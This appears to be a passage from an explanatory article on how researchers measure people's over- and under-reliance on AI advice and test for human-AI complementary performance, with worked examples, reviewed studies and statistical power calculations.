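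The two rates use only the 18 cases where the first answer and the advice differed, so they are imprecise for individuals. Ana's self-reliance rate is 3 out of 6, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%.

Researchers also have to say which denominator they use to calculate over-reliance. Ana followed 5 of the 8 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 63% by the simplest definition. If we count only the wrong recommendations where her own first answer was right, she followed 3 of 6, or 50%. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides those 3 cases by all 18 disagreements, which gives 17%.

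### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 studies qualified, most of them from 2023 to 2025.

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
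| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differed | 5 |

Twenty of the studies had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice in at least some conditions. Twenty used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Interventions meant to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The studies measured different things, so this tally is a poor guide to which interventions work.

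Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their review probably makes the field look more careful than it is. Even the studies they kept measured over-reliance (13) more often than under-reliance (8), although a person can lose as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

The terminology varies too. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" when a person corrects her own mistake by following good advice. The paper lists all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of which can be right or wrong. If researchers publish the number of decisions in each combination, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

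### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Both of Schemmer's rates evaluate decisions in hindsight, so they count some sensible ones as mistakes, as in the earlier delayed-flight example.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that hindsight can also lead researchers to contradictory conclusions. A team doing worse than the AI alone suggests that people should have followed the AI more. But researchers who examine the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

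Their solution is to ask what a perfect reasoner would have done with the same information. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's. They then compare four scores:

- The **baseline** is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
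- The **benchmark** is the best score that anyone could expect from choosing case by case with the available information.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score that anyone could expect at the person's own reliance level.
- The **actual score** is what the person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and her actual score then has two parts:

reliance loss = benchmark − constrained benchmark

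discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − actual score

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline to compare different tasks.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option cases. In the 50 ordinary cases, the AI is right 40 times and the person 10 times. In the 50 unusual cases, the AI is right 15 times and the person 35 times. Anyone can tell which cases are unusual, but nothing else distinguishes the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

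Always following the AI scores 55, and never following it scores 45, so the baseline is 55. The best policy follows the AI on ordinary cases and the person on unusual ones, and scores 40 + 35 = 75. The table shows the average results of three other policies, which each pick cases at random within a type.

| AI followed on | Reliance level | Actual score | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
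|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ordinary, 25 unusual | 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 ordinary, 25 unusual | 75% | 65 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 ordinary, 35 unusual | 75% | 55 | 65 | 10 | 10 |

The person in the top row follows the AI exactly as often as she should but still has the lowest score. She needs to learn which cases are unusual, and telling her to trust the AI more or less wouldn't teach her that. The person in the middle row already knows which cases are unusual but should follow the AI less often.

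Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments this way. One was Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than people that even the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the study was poorly suited to testing complementary performance. In the same study, telling people the AI's accuracy produced about the same reliance loss as highlighting the words that influenced the AI, but less discrimination loss.

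On the LSAT questions used by Bansal and colleagues, people followed the AI more often than was best, but the reanalysis found very little reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. On this evidence, warning people against trusting the AI too much would have gained them little, although the original paper suggested that over-reliance might explain why explanations had not helped.

The third experiment, the rearrest study by Fogliato and colleagues, had found no clear difference in accuracy between answering before seeing the prediction and seeing it immediately. Guo and colleagues found that answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. An overall score would partly hide these opposite changes.

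Calculating the benchmark is the difficult step. When every case is a different text, a program can use the text to identify the right answer, so the benchmark reaches its maximum. Some of the discrimination loss is then due to unavoidable bad luck. The main reanalysis has this weakness. As a check, the researchers grouped similar cases and calculated the best choice for each group, and they report that their conclusions held. The method also doesn't cover numerical estimates, where a person may settle on a figure between her own and the AI's.

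### Can choosing between two answers be complementary?

Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a human-AI pair cannot achieve complementarity if the final answer is always either the human's or the AI's, however well the person chooses between them. This seems to rule out complementary performance in most of these experiments.

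The result depends on a stricter definition than the usual one. In the original 100-case example, the human made 30 errors and the AI 15, and one person with the AI's advice made 13. The usual definition compares totals over the whole set:

smaller of the two error totals − team's errors = 15 − 13 = 2

The result is positive, so there is complementary performance. Ferrario instead takes the better of the two answers on each case and then adds up the errors. Since only 7 cases defeated both the human and the AI, the calculation becomes:

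errors left after taking the better answer on each case − team's errors = 7 − 13 = −6

The comparison is now with the ceiling, so the score can't be positive. Even a person who chose perfectly would make 7 errors, the same number as the ceiling, and score zero. The final answer on each case is one of the two available answers, so it can't be better than the better one. Since this holds on every case, it also holds for the average.

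The theorem is correct, but it doesn't contradict any experiment that found complementary performance over a set of cases. Ferrario accepts both definitions as legitimate and argues for using the stricter one when individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. Suppose two patients need a dose estimate. The doctor is off by 0 units for the first and 4 for the second, the AI is off by 4 and 0, and together they are off by 1 each time. The team's average error is 1, compared with 2 for the doctor or the AI alone, but for each patient one of them had a perfect estimate.

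However, a hospital can't know in advance which estimate is perfect. When it decides whether to involve doctors, it is choosing between the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together, so it needs to compare these options over a whole set of cases. The distance to the ceiling is worth reporting separately because it measures how much the pair missed.

Teams can beat the stricter standard when they produce an answer that neither party gave. If the true value is 100 and a person says 90 while an AI says 120, their average of 105 is closer than either. Averaging probabilities can't do this. Suppose a person gives a 60% chance that a review is fake and the AI gives 80%. Any average falls between the two, so it is worse than the AI's estimate if the review is fake and worse than the person's if it is genuine. If fake and genuine reviews are equally common, combining the two estimates as independent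 evidence gives about 86%, which is better than both if the review is fake but worse than both if it is genuine.

### Time and the cost of errors

Complementary performance is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't distinguish a tiny gain from a large one or reflect the effort behind it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) proposes that researchers look for "efficient complementarity", which takes account of the size of the gain and the time, attention and training needed to achieve it.

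For instance, the person who scored 87 in the 100-case example made two more correct decisions than the AI. If she spent two minutes on each case, she spent 100 minutes per extra correct decision. That may be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for hotel reviews.

Researchers should report time and accuracy separately, because a combined measure such as correct decisions per hour can reward rushing. They should also report the median time, because a few participants who leave the task open during a break can distort the mean. If one form of help makes people slower, researchers can give a comparison group the same amount of time without that help to test whether the help or the extra time improved decisions.

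Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In an example from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100. The total loss from ten errors can therefore range from 500 to 1,000.

Suppose an AI and a doctor with its advice screen the same 1,000 scans:

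| | Missed dangers | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Human with AI | 4 | 126 | 87% |

The doctor makes six fewer misses than the AI but raises 36 more false alarms. She improves on the AI if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers should choose how to weight the two errors before they see the results, or report the ratio at which the conclusion changes, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for bail decisions.

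### How many decisions?

Suppose researchers want to know whether adding evidence to an AI's advice raises people's accuracy from 85% to 88%. They plan to compare two groups and want 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is 3 points, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of independent decisions per group is:

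*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.88 and *p*₂ = 0.85, that is about 2,030. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. The within-person correlation measures how much. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but at 85% accuracy it means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation is *r*, researchers need to multiply the number of decisions by:

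1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With 30 decisions per person, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the study needs about 4,980 decisions from 166 people in each group.

| Decisions per person | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| 10 | 2,950 | 295 |
| 30 | 4,980 | 166 |
| 100 | 12,100 | 121 |

Each additional decision per person helps less than the last. Even with unlimited decisions, the study would need just over 100 people per group to average out differences in their skill.

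The 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 participants. A study that divides that many people among four conditions, with each person making 30 decisions, has 80% power to detect a gain of about 4 percentage points over a baseline of 85%. It will often miss smaller gains, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the help had no effect.

A within-subjects design needs fewer people because differences in skill largely cancel out. If each person makes 15 decisions in each condition and everyone benefits about equally, about 130 people in total are enough, compared with 332 for the two separate groups. The reduction is smaller if some people benefit much more than others.

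### Few decisions involve an AI error

If an AI is 85% accurate, a person who makes 30 decisions with it will see 4.5 AI errors on average, and about one person in 20 will see no more than one. In the 100-case example, people would have been right on their own for just over half of the AI's errors. At that rate, each person has only two or three chances to show self-reliance. Researchers can't classify individuals as over-reliant from so little data, but they can pool the decisions of many people.

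Suppose people catch 30% of the AI's errors, and a study aims to detect a rise to 40%. With the same within-person correlation, each group needs about 415 decisions on AI errors, which takes 92 people. Detecting a rise to 35% takes about 360 people per group. A study large enough to detect a difference in overall accuracy may therefore be too small to detect a modest change in how often people catch the AI's errors.

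Enriching the sample with AI errors, as described earlier, yields more of these decisions from each person.

### Enough cases as well as enough people

Researchers can use these calculations to work out how many people they need, but their results also have to generalise to new cases. If 166 people all judge the same 30 cases, the study collects 4,980 decisions but samples only 30 cases. One unusually persuasive wrong answer from the AI could change the result, and recruiting more people wouldn't reduce that risk.

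The problem is worse in comparisons with the AI alone, because the AI gives only one answer per case. Suppose people accept 97% of an AI's correct advice and catch 37% of its errors. If the AI is 85% accurate, they score 88%, 3 points more than the AI alone. The measured gain depends on how many AI errors the sample contains, and a random sample of 30 cases could easily contain two or eight. Even with an unlimited number of people, researchers would need about 180 random cases for 80% power to detect this gain. They would need more if some errors are much easier to catch than others.

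A practical solution is to give different people different cases. If 166 people each judge 30 cases chosen at random from 300, each case gets about 17 judgements. Researchers who know the AI's error rate from a much larger pool can also fix the share of AI errors in the sample, so that it doesn't vary by chance, and then reweight the results to match the known rate.

The analysis then has to account for both people and cases. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

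log odds of a correct decision = average + effect of the condition + person's skill + easiness of the case

The model estimates how much people vary in skill and cases in difficulty, and uses both to calculate the uncertainty in the effect of the condition. Statisticians call these crossed effects because each person judges many cases and many people judge each case. Researchers should also let the effect of the condition vary between people and between cases, and estimate it separately for right and wrong advice. Otherwise, the model would fit the same benefit from advice on every case, even though wrong advice helps less than right advice.

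This model's results are in log odds, which few readers can interpret, so researchers should convert them into percentage points. A change in log odds that moves someone at 50% by about 5 points moves someone at 90% by less than 2.

A simpler method is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw random samples from their data and see how much the result varies. They need to sample whole people and whole cases rather than individual decisions. In the worked example by Guo and colleagues, 200 people make 20 decisions each, and the procedure samples from the 4,000 decisions. If the procedure treats those decisions as independent and the within-person correlation is 0.05, the confidence intervals will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, even before allowing for differences between cases.

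### Testing against both the human and the AI

Campagner and colleagues treat beating the AI and beating the unaided human as two separate conditions, and a study that claims complementary performance should test both. Researchers don't have to use a stricter significance level for the two tests, because the claim requires both to succeed.

Requiring the team to beat both the unaided human and the AI alone reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64%. Raising that to 80% requires about 30% more data. With a strong AI, the comparison with the unaided human is usually easy to pass, so researchers should base the sample size on the comparison with the AI.

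Researchers should test whether the average score across all participants is higher than the AI's, not count how many individuals beat the AI. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten cases, and each participant overrides one recommendation at random. Three in ten participants will happen to override a wrong recommendation and score 80%, above the AI's 70%. The rest will override a correct one and score 60%, so the average is only 66%.

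A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the team and the AI are equally accurate. If the team leads by 1 point and the confidence interval runs from −3 to +5, the team could be either more or less accurate than the AI. Researchers who want to show that involving a person does no harm should state in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

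### Thresholds need separate data

Jain and colleagues chose a routing threshold on the same cases they used to report its accuracy, which tends to overstate the gain. Suppose routing has no real benefit, and the measured gain at each threshold has a standard error of 1 point. If the results at ten thresholds were independent, the best would show a gain of about 1.5 points by chance. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the exaggeration is smaller in practice, but it still matters because the gains researchers hope to find are often only 1 or 2 points.

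They should therefore choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, as Xu and colleagues did. All decisions about the same case must go in the same set. Otherwise, a threshold can do well on the test set because of quirks in the cases used to choose it. The same applies to a formula that combines human and AI answers, and to the grouping of similar cases in the decision-theoretic benchmark.

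When there are too few cases to set some aside for testing, researchers can use cross-validation. They divide the cases into, say, five parts, choose the threshold using four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. This way, every case is used for testing, and the threshold applied to it is always chosen without it.

### Group votes and individual answers

If three people are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority is right 84% of the time. A study that compared the majority vote of three AI-assisted people with the answers of one unaided person could therefore report a 9-point gain even if the advice had no effect.

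Researchers should compare assisted individuals with unaided individuals, and majority votes by assisted people with votes by the same number of unaided people. The two comparisons can give different answers, because advice makes people's errors more alike. Suppose advice raises individual accuracy from 75% to 80%, but on 10 of every 100 cases everyone follows the same wrong recommendation. If people's other errors are independent, a majority vote by three assisted people is right 87% of the time, compared with 84% for three unaided people. Advice therefore raises individual accuracy by 5 points but majority accuracy by only about half that. The suggested answers tested by Xu and colleagues also raised individual accuracy much more than majority accuracy.

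Votes also provide less data, because each case produces one result no matter how many people vote. Suppose a group's vote is right on 88% of cases and the AI on 85%, and only one of the two is right on 15% of cases. Researchers would need about 1,300 cases for 80% power to detect the difference. If one person will decide each case in the workplace, researchers should make individual accuracy the main measure and save the expense.
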